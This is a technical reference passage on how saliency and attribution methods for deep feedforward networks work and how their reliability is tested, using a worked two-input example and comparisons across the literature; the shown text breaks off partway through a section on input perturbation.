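# Explaining the predictions of deep feedforward networks: how training and regularisation affect interpretability

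## Feedforward networks, their training and how attributions are computed

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as one score for each of a thousand kinds of object. It computes the output layer by layer, without loops. A large network has many millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them why one photograph received a high score for "gazelle" and another did not. Attribution methods address this problem one prediction at a time, by giving each input feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. The list of scores is called an attribution, and an attribution for an image, displayed as an image, is called a saliency map.

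Training shapes the quantities from which attribution methods compute their scores, so two networks that predict equally well can yield very different attributions. People usually apply these methods to a finished network without considering how it was trained. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found that an image classifier's saliency maps changed markedly when only its final layer was trained with a different loss. According to Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, most attempts to improve explanations have changed the attribution method without examining the effect of training.

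### Layers, loss and training

A layer consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear activation function to the sum. If aᵢ stands for the outputs of the previous layer, neuron j computes

aⱼ = ReLU(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ).

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a very common activation function. It computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some nonlinearity, a stack of layers would compute only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With ReLU, the network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output within each region is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The slope changes abruptly at the borders between regions.

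In a multilayer perceptron, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. In a convolutional network, a neuron takes input from a small patch, and all positions in the image share the same weights, so the outputs for one set of weights form a grid called a feature map. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines them by attention, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input.

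The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits yₖ into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(yₖ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ).

A loss function measures how wrong the output is on a training example. For classification it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

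Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Stochastic gradient descent starts from random weights, takes a small random batch of examples, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a small step against its derivative. It repeats this with new batches, often hundreds of thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule from the output back to the first layer. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

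Many sets of weights fit the same data. Regularisation is any addition to training that favours some of these solutions over others. Weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero, and dropout switches off a random share of the units at every training step. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a study of convolutional networks, gives a typical recipe. Its networks were trained for 350 passes through CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. Dropout removed 20 per cent of the inputs and half of the units after each pooling stage, weight decay had a strength of 0.001, and the learning rate fell by a factor of ten after passes 200, 250 and 300. The best network trained without extra altered images misclassified 9.08 per cent of the test set. The experimenters chose these settings for accuracy and computing time, but each setting also affects the weights a network learns and therefore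 the explanations of its predictions.

One small network will serve for the calculations that follow:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a simple network to illustrate saturation, in which a feature has already had its full effect and further change makes no difference. A network of this kind has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one hidden neuron h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and the output 1 − h. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ + x₂ rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, so either input alone can bring it to 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The baseline, an input that stands for the absence of both features, is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

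### What a good attribution would be

An attribution should measure how much each feature contributed to a particular output of a particular network. Four properties affect whether it succeeds, and people often confuse them with one another.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the network relies on. *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based methods by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), describes one practical version, in which removing the features with high scores should greatly reduce the network's performance. Stability is how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Localisation is the share of the attribution that falls on the object being classified. Gairola and colleagues calculate it by dividing the sum of the positive scores inside the object's region by the sum of all positive scores in the image. Plausibility is whether a person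 finds the map convincing.

An attribution map can have some of these properties and lack others. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports that, in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, its method marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. If the network uses the leaf to recognise the butterfly, a faithful map has to include the leaf and so loses localisation. A procedure that ignored the network and outlined the most prominent object would produce stable, well-localised and plausible maps, but they would not explain the network's prediction. Faithfulness matters most, but it is also the hardest property to check, because the true contributions are unknown and the available tests are all indirect.

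### Slopes at the input and around it

The input gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated its use by considering a linear model. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x₀ it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives ∂y/∂xᵢ at x₀. A single backward pass computes all of these derivatives by continuing the backpropagation used in training past the first layer to the pixels. To draw a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of the derivatives and kept the largest one across the colour channels of each pixel.

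They differentiated the logit. For a companion technique, which generates a picture typical of a class, they explained that they preferred the logit to the softmax probability because a class's probability can rise merely from a fall in the scores of other classes.

For the example network at (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The ReLU returns zero, and still does if either input changes slightly, so the output stays at 1 and the input gradient is (0, 0). This gradient correctly describes the output's sensitivity to small changes, but it is useless for dividing credit for the output because it implies that neither sensor contributed to the alarm.

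Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is exactly the term that the feature adds to the sum. In the example it is again (0, 0). As Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*, if 0 encodes black, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Biases also cause sudden jumps in the attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a neuron ReLU(x − 10), for which gradient times input is 0 when x is just below 10 and slightly more than 10 when x is just above it, although the output has barely moved from zero. The method then assigns −10 to the bias, so that the attributions sum to the output.

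Such jumps add up in a deep network. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image along a segment so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel swung widely. They concluded that the slope at one exact point means less than a local average, and proposed SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting gradients:

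SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂xᵢ, with noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Judging by eye, they got the best maps with σ between 10 and 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, show that the average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network's function. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs until they are averaged. Taking absolute values first gives a quantity that is not the gradient of any blurred function.

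SmoothGrad does not solve the problem in this example. The noise must lower x₁ + x₂ by more than 1 to reach the region where the output slopes. With σ = 0.2, this happens about twice in ten thousand draws, so the expected scores are (0.0002, 0.0002). Even with σ = 0.5, they are only (0.08, 0.08).

### Slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, takes in slopes from much further away. It draws a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has travelled:

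IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, which Sundararajan and colleagues found accurate to within 5 per cent. The method satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends. Completeness also provides a check on the calculation. If the scores don't add up to the difference in outputs, more points are needed.

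In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the two inputs add up to 2α. The slope with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5, and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). The two scores add up to 1, which is the increase from f(0, 0) to f(1, 1).

### Scores passed back through the weights

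Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output as a quantity to hand back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation constraint: the relevance scores of the neurons in every layer must add up to the output. Many rules meet the constraint, including some that make no sense, so it does not determine an attribution by itself. Their main proposal splits the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's sum:

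Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) × Rⱼ.

An input that reduced the magnitude of the sum receives relevance of the opposite sign. The rule is undefined when the denominator is zero, so users add a small number ε to the denominator to prevent this. The common version, called the ε-rule, also includes the bias in the denominator.

For many networks, the ε-rule of LRP with ε set to zero is equivalent to gradient times input. The derivation in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) starts by assuming that the relevance of neuron j equals its full sum zⱼ, bias included, times the derivative of the output f with respect to zⱼ. The rule divides by zⱼ, which cancels and leaves aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂zⱼ as the relevance of neuron i in the layer below, where aᵢ is its activation. By the chain rule, this equals aᵢ times the derivative of the output with respect to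 aᵢ, so the same form carries over from layer to layer down to the input. ReLU preserves this form because an active ReLU passes its input on unchanged, while for an inactive one both the relevance and the product of input and gradient are zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reached the same conclusion for all piecewise linear activation functions.

In the example, the hidden neuron h is 0 at (1, 1), so it contributes nothing to the output of 1. All the relevance goes to the output neuron's bias, and the inputs receive (0, 0). Relevance is therefore conserved only if we count the bias as a recipient.

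Transformers need additional rules because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes rules that approximate the attention and softmax steps by linear functions near the current input. A simpler variant treats the attention weights as constants and sends no relevance through them, so the explanation omits any influence an input has by changing those weights.

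DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also works back through the layers but compares each neuron's value with its value on a baseline input. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of an activation function, which backpropagation would use, with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. In the example, the sum inside the ReLU goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, and the attribution is (0.5, 0.5) even though the slope at the input is zero.

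*Striving for Simplicity* introduced guided backpropagation, which sets the backward signal at each ReLU to zero if the ReLU's input was negative, as ordinary backpropagation does, and also if the signal itself is negative. The aim was to show only what raises the activation of a chosen neuron. The pictures are sharp, but the result is no longer the gradient of anything. In the example, the output falls as h rises, so the signal that arrives at h is −1 and the method sets it to zero, whatever the input. Guided backpropagation therefore gives (0, 0) at (1, 1) and also at (0.2, 0.2), where both inputs raise the output with a slope of 1.

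Grad-CAM stops at an intermediate layer, usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose that layer because its neurons respond to whole parts of objects while the grid still preserves their position. For each feature map Aₖ, the method averages the derivative of the class logit y over all positions of the grid, and uses the average as a weight:

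αₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over the grid; map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).

The final ReLU keeps only the regions that contribute positively to the class score. In VGG, a widely used image classifier, the grid is 14 by 14, so the enlarged map can show where a cat is but is too blurry to show whether its stripes mattered. Grad-CAM needs feature maps, so it does not apply to the two-input example.

### Methods that use outputs only

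The remaining methods need no access to the inside of the network. They alter the input and record what happens to the output.

Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to find which parts of a scene affect a classifier's output. The score of feature i is f(x) minus the output with feature i set to its baseline value. Each score requires one more run of the network, so large images can need many runs. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took a tiny fraction of the computation. In the example, f(0, 1), f(1, 0) and f(1, 1) all equal 1, so covering either input alone doesn't change the output, and occlusion gives (0, 0).

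LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. It switches random sets of features off, runs the network on each altered input, and fits a weighted sum

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Altered inputs that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The coefficients φᵢ are the attribution, and they depend on how fast that influence declines. Suppose that each absent feature halves it. The four combinations (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) then have weights 1, ½, ½ and ¼ and outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the best fit has coefficients (⅓, ⅓). With equal weights the coefficients are (0.5, 0.5), and as the weight of (0, 0) shrinks to nothing they go to (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues raise this as an objection: nothing guarantees that the altered inputs leave the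 flat part of the function.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint profit among the players. The features are the players, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of a feature is the average change in output when it joins, over all orders in which the d features could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all sets S without i.

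In the example, the two inputs can be added in two orders. If x₁ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1; if it is added second, the output is already 1 and does not change. The average contribution of x₁ is therefore 0.5. The same holds for x₂, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values are complete.

The formula requires 2^d evaluations of v. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. For larger inputs, software samples random feature orders or uses KernelSHAP, which fits the same kind of weighted sum as LIME but weights the inputs so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. These weights are infinite for the inputs with all features present and with none, so the fitted sum must agree with the network at both. In the example, this forces the two coefficients to add up to 1, and symmetry makes them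 equal, so each is 1/2.

A harder problem is deciding how to represent an absent feature. One option replaces it with a baseline value or with values from other examples, regardless of the remaining features. Another replaces it with values that are likely given those features. The two options give different attributions when features are correlated. Suppose a network returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and both features are 0 in half of the data and 1 in the other half. At (1, 1), filling in values from other examples regardless of the remaining feature gives attributions of (0.5, 0). Filling in likely values gives (0.25, 0.25), because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. The second attribution credits a feature that the network never uses. It reflects the data as much as the network, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to explain the network's own computation. The usual objection to the first option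 is that it evaluates the network on combinations that never occur, such as (0, 1), where the output may mean little.

### Why the methods disagree about one function

The following table collects the results for f at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one.

| Method | What it uses | Scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | slope at the input | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | slope at the input, values of the features | (0, 0) |
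| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | slopes near the input | (0.0002, 0.0002) |
| Integrated Gradients | slopes along a path from the baseline | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LRP, ε-rule | internal weights and activations | (0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | internal weights, activations at input and baseline | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Guided backpropagation | internal weights, with negative signals removed | (0, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | feature maps and the logit's slopes with respect to them | does not apply |
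| Occlusion | outputs with one feature replaced | (0, 0) |
| LIME | outputs with sets of features replaced | (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), depending on weights |
| Shapley values | outputs for every set of features | (0.5, 0.5) |

The scores differ because the methods compare f(1, 1) with different things, not because anything about the function is unknown. The input gradient compares it with outputs for inputs an infinitesimal step away, and occlusion compares it with f(0, 1) and f(1, 0). All of those inputs lie on the plateau where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also take into account f(0, 0) and the rise from there. Both results are sound, but they answer different questions. Scores of (0, 0) correctly describe what would happen if one sensor failed: nothing, because the other would still set off the alarm. Scores that share out the rise from 0 to 1 must add up to 1,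 and equal shares are the obvious choice for two inputs with identical roles.

Attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 0 to both inputs for the same network and input, because the alarm is already on at the baseline and there is no increase in output to attribute. Complete methods can also disagree with each other. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the path, while Shapley values attribute ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised this example, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

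Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a saliency map should state the baseline, the path and the meaning of absence behind it. That is good advice, but it should not be used to justify every method. Guided backpropagation gives (0, 0) at (0.2, 0.2), which is not the answer to any reasonable question, since raising either input raises the output and removing either one lowers it.

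### What the predictions leave open

So far the function has been fixed, but training only requires a function that gives suitable outputs on the training data, and many functions do. Suppose the data consist of (0, 0) with target 0 and (1, 1) with target 1. Both f and the function that returns x₁ and ignores x₂ fit these examples, but for the second function the input gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values at (1, 1) all become (1, 0).

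More data narrow the choice. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) join the training set, both with the target 1, the data fix the output for every combination of present and absent features. That settles occlusion and Shapley values for this baseline, but it leaves the slopes free. The function

f(x₁, x₂) + 1.5 × x₁x₂(x₁ − x₂)

has the same four outputs as f, because the added term is zero at each of the four inputs. Its gradient at (1, 1) is (1.5, −1.5) instead of (0, 0), and Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

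Training constrains an image classifier far less. Few of its training photographs have a grey square in the middle or have faded halfway to black, so even the outputs that occlusion and Shapley values need are mostly extrapolation. The straight path from a zero baseline also runs through regions without data, where, as Sarpong and Commey note, training does not constrain the slopes. Cross-entropy has no term for the slope at any input, or for the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the input moves. It does not fix the logits either, because softmax gives the same probabilities when all of them shift by the same amount.

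Internal weights can differ even between networks that agree on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

Both return zero whenever x₁ is below 1, and above that they compute the same difference. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the left version and (2, −1) for the right. LRP's proportional rule gives the same results as DeepLIFT when the bias is left out of the denominator. The ε-rule, which counts the bias, gives (3, −1) for both, as it must if it equals gradient times input. A method has implementation invariance if it always gives equal attributions for equal functions. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and Shapley-based scores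 have this property and DeepLIFT and LRP lack it, though for LRP this evidently depends on the rule.

A network with more weights than its function requires can end training in either form, depending only on its initial weights. A user would then see different explanations for networks that behave identically. The problem is larger for slopes and outputs away from the data, because there the functions themselves differ. Some part of the training run determines all these quantities, whether the loss function, the activation functions, the regularisation, the optimiser or the seed. Which of the quantities that attribution methods use are left undetermined by the predictions, and what determines them instead?

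## How the reliability of an attribution is tested

To show that one way of training gives better explanations than another, researchers need a way to tell good attributions from bad ones. The true contributions are unknown, so they test whether an attribution behaves as a correct one should. They randomise the network's weights and check that the attribution changes, delete the features with the highest scores and measure the effect on accuracy, plant a feature that decides the output and check that the attribution highlights it, or alter the input in a way that should not affect the attribution and check that it stays the same. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, and every test sometimes gives the wrong result.

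### Randomising the weights

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a network, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether attributions depend on the network at all. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers and computed the map again, then did the same for each layer below until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, this took 17 stages. They compared each new map with the original by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

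In a second experiment, the labels of the training images were shuffled and a new network was trained on them. It reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new ones. An attribution that reflects the relation between images and labels should differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed in both experiments. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not change, however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed for the same reason. When the labels were shuffled, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit in an image of a handwritten zero.

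With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply a slope by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline, and an image multiplied by random numbers still resembles the image. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this by leaving out the multiplier, which cut the similarity between the maps of the original and the randomised Inception network by about half. In a text classifier, the scores changed as soon as randomisation began, with or without the multiplier, because a word's score is a sum over many internal dimensions, in which positive and negative terms cancel.

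Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, kept the multiplier and added a competition between classes. A pixel keeps a positive score only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. In a random network with k classes, each class is equally likely to win, so a pixel goes blank with probability 1 − 1/k. With a thousand classes, the competition removes almost everything, including the image's outline, so the method passes. Removing the outline is a real improvement for anyone who judges maps by eye, but a pass shows only that the attribution depends on the weights, not that the surviving scores are correct.

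### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained the failure with a network that has random weights, one convolutional layer and one output layer. Take a patch y of the image. Filter i, with weights wᵢ, responds if wᵢ · y is positive, and vᵢ is the weight from that response to the class logit. The input gradient at the patch is then

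Σ vᵢwᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0.

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it replaces each weight vᵢ with max(0, vᵢ). The filters that respond to a patch y all point roughly towards y. Their components in other directions are random and cancel, so a sum with only positive weights points along y. The method therefore produces a copy of every patch, and together the copies make up the image, whichever class the method was supposed to explain. In the ordinary gradient, the vᵢ have random signs, so the copies cancel and only noise remains. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

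The derivation assumes random weights, so it does not directly apply to trained networks. But when Nie and colleagues gave a trained VGG-16 network an image of a tabby cat, the guided backpropagation map was almost the same whichever class logit they started from, while the input gradient changed greatly.

Some rules of layer-wise relevance propagation fail for another reason, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced to matrix multiplication. These rules pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix without negative entries. For example, if each of two neurons sends two thirds of its relevance to the neuron below it and one third to that neuron's neighbour, relevance that starts entirely in the first neuron becomes (0.67, 0.33) after one layer, (0.56, 0.44) after two and (0.52, 0.48) after three. Relevance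 that starts in the second neuron becomes (0.48, 0.52) after three layers, which is nearly the same. The class being explained sets the starting point, which after many layers affects only the overall scale of the scores. In VGG-16, one such rule gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. The proportional rule of LRP, which for many networks equals gradient times input, also avoids it, so an assessment of LRP is informative only if it names the rule. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such modified methods more favourably, as producing maps that represent the input information that went into a decision instead of scoring the inputs. This would explain why practitioners have used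 the maps successfully to find spurious cues, but it also implies that the maps are not attributions in the sense used in this reference.

### What a failed randomisation test means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome of comparing maps from a trained network and a random one depends on the task. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit, so both networks may respond to it. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks and would not be evidence against the method. They built tasks in which the two networks should respond differently. In one, each image combined a photograph from a class that determined the label, such as an espresso, with one from a class that did not, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation and the input gradient both passed this test. For example, guided backpropagation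 marked both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

This shows that guided backpropagation's attributions depend on training. It does not contradict the earlier result, because Yona and Greenfeld compared the trained network with networks whose lower layers also differed from it. Differences in those layers can alter the attributions even if the method is insensitive to the top layers.

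Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the way the test measures change. For two maps A and B, one factor of SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so this factor is close to zero and the test registers a large change. A random number generator would get an excellent score. Input gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an unearned advantage over smoother maps.

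Their other criticism is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should not change completely. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lawn, no set of weights above them can make it affect the output. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the logits before and after randomising one layer remained clearly correlated. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, the less active group has only about a 3 per cent chance of matching the more active group's positive contribution to a neuron with random weights.

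They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods. They suggest revising it by counting only features to which the lower layers respond, leaving out what passes through skip connections, or randomising from the bottom up. The first two revisions must be adapted to each architecture, which makes the test less general. The case against guided backpropagation still stands despite these criticisms, because its near-identical maps for different classes came from an intact network and do not depend on SSIM or randomisation.

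### Deleting features

A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral value such as grey and records how far the accuracy or the class score falls. A steep fall counts in the method's favour. Binder and colleagues ran a version of this test that replaced patches with blurred ones, and guided backpropagation clearly beat the input gradient and Integrated Gradients. The two kinds of test thus gave opposite rankings. One plausible reason is that a map of the most prominent object often covers pixels that matter for any class, so deleting them lowers the score even if the map does not depend on the class in question.

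A deeper problem with deletion is that a photograph full of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall either because the network has lost information or because the input is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this effect on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a common classifier. Its accuracy was 76.68 per cent on unaltered images and fell to 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53 per cent. The altered images therefore still contained enough information to classify most of them, and most of the original fall was due to unfamiliarity.

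Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. It computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked fraction of each image's pixels with the average colour, trains new networks from random weights on the modified images, and measures their accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods this way on three datasets and trained five networks for each setting. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, where a lower figure means a better ranking.

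| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from input gradients | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, from input gradients | 10.41 |

The three basic methods did worse than chance. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants of it did extremely well: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Part of the difference arises because the basic methods rank pixels with strongly negative scores last. Squaring the scores of a single map was enough to raise the basic methods slightly above chance.

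These figures need care, because the networks that ROAR tests are not the network that the attribution explains. In the earlier example, a network returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are always equal in the data. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to x₁. If we delete x₁ and retrain, the new network uses x₂, accuracy stays the same, and ROAR scores the correct attribution as worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and test several levels of deletion, since accuracy should drop once all the copies are gone. That helps with a few duplicated features, but in photographs, where neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, it also favours maps that remove whole blocks. In a ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) improved its own method's result to the level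 of Grad-CAM just by smoothing the maps.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw. The shape of the deleted region, or mask, can itself reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution marks the object, the test greys it out, and the retrained network reads the answer from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another,

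I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′),

where x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third would offset the second, but it is zero whenever the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, as it is with a uniform grey.

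The masks can leak a lot of information about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values, and it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

Their replacement, Remove and Debias (ROAD), hides which pixels were deleted by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each adjacent pixel, 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. The altered images are also closer to those the network was trained on, so retraining makes little difference. The rankings of eight methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 with this filling, compared with 0.15 with a uniform one. Without retraining, the test takes less than 1 per cent of ROAR's computing time.

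ROAD also changed how the methods ranked. With a uniform filling and retraining, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients came last among four variants when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. With ROAD's filling it came first, ahead of the squared and variance versions that had done so well in ROAR. This shows that the choice of filling alone can reverse a ranking, though it does not refute the results of Hooker and colleagues, because they used larger images and other networks.

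### Planting a feature of known importance

Yona and Greenfeld's tasks avoid deletion. Because only one of the two photographs determines the label, a correct attribution for an accurate network should fall on that photograph. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) similarly uses a backdoor, a small pattern that makes a network output a chosen class whenever it appears in the image, so the cause of the prediction is known. The benchmark also avoids most of the mask leak, since the pixels it restores come from the clean image and carry no information about the chosen class.

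Passing such a test is strong evidence that the method can find a cause of this kind. However, the designer controls the data but not the network, so the network may rely on an unintended cue, and a faithful map will then look wrong. The espresso-and-baboon network had a test accuracy of only about 77 per cent, so some scores on the irrelevant photograph could have reflected what the network used. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites evidence that results on data with a known answer do not necessarily hold for real datasets, where the evidence for a class can be spread over textures, parts and background.

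### Perturbing the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a perturbation that makes no difference to the prediction. They added a constant m to every input and subtracted w · m from the bias of each first-layer neuron. The two changes cancel:

w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b.

Every later activation is the same in both networks, so the second network is the first with its input written on a different scale. In the experiment, one network took MNIST pixels from 0 to 1 as input and the other took them from −1 to 0. Both had an accuracy of 98.3 per cent.

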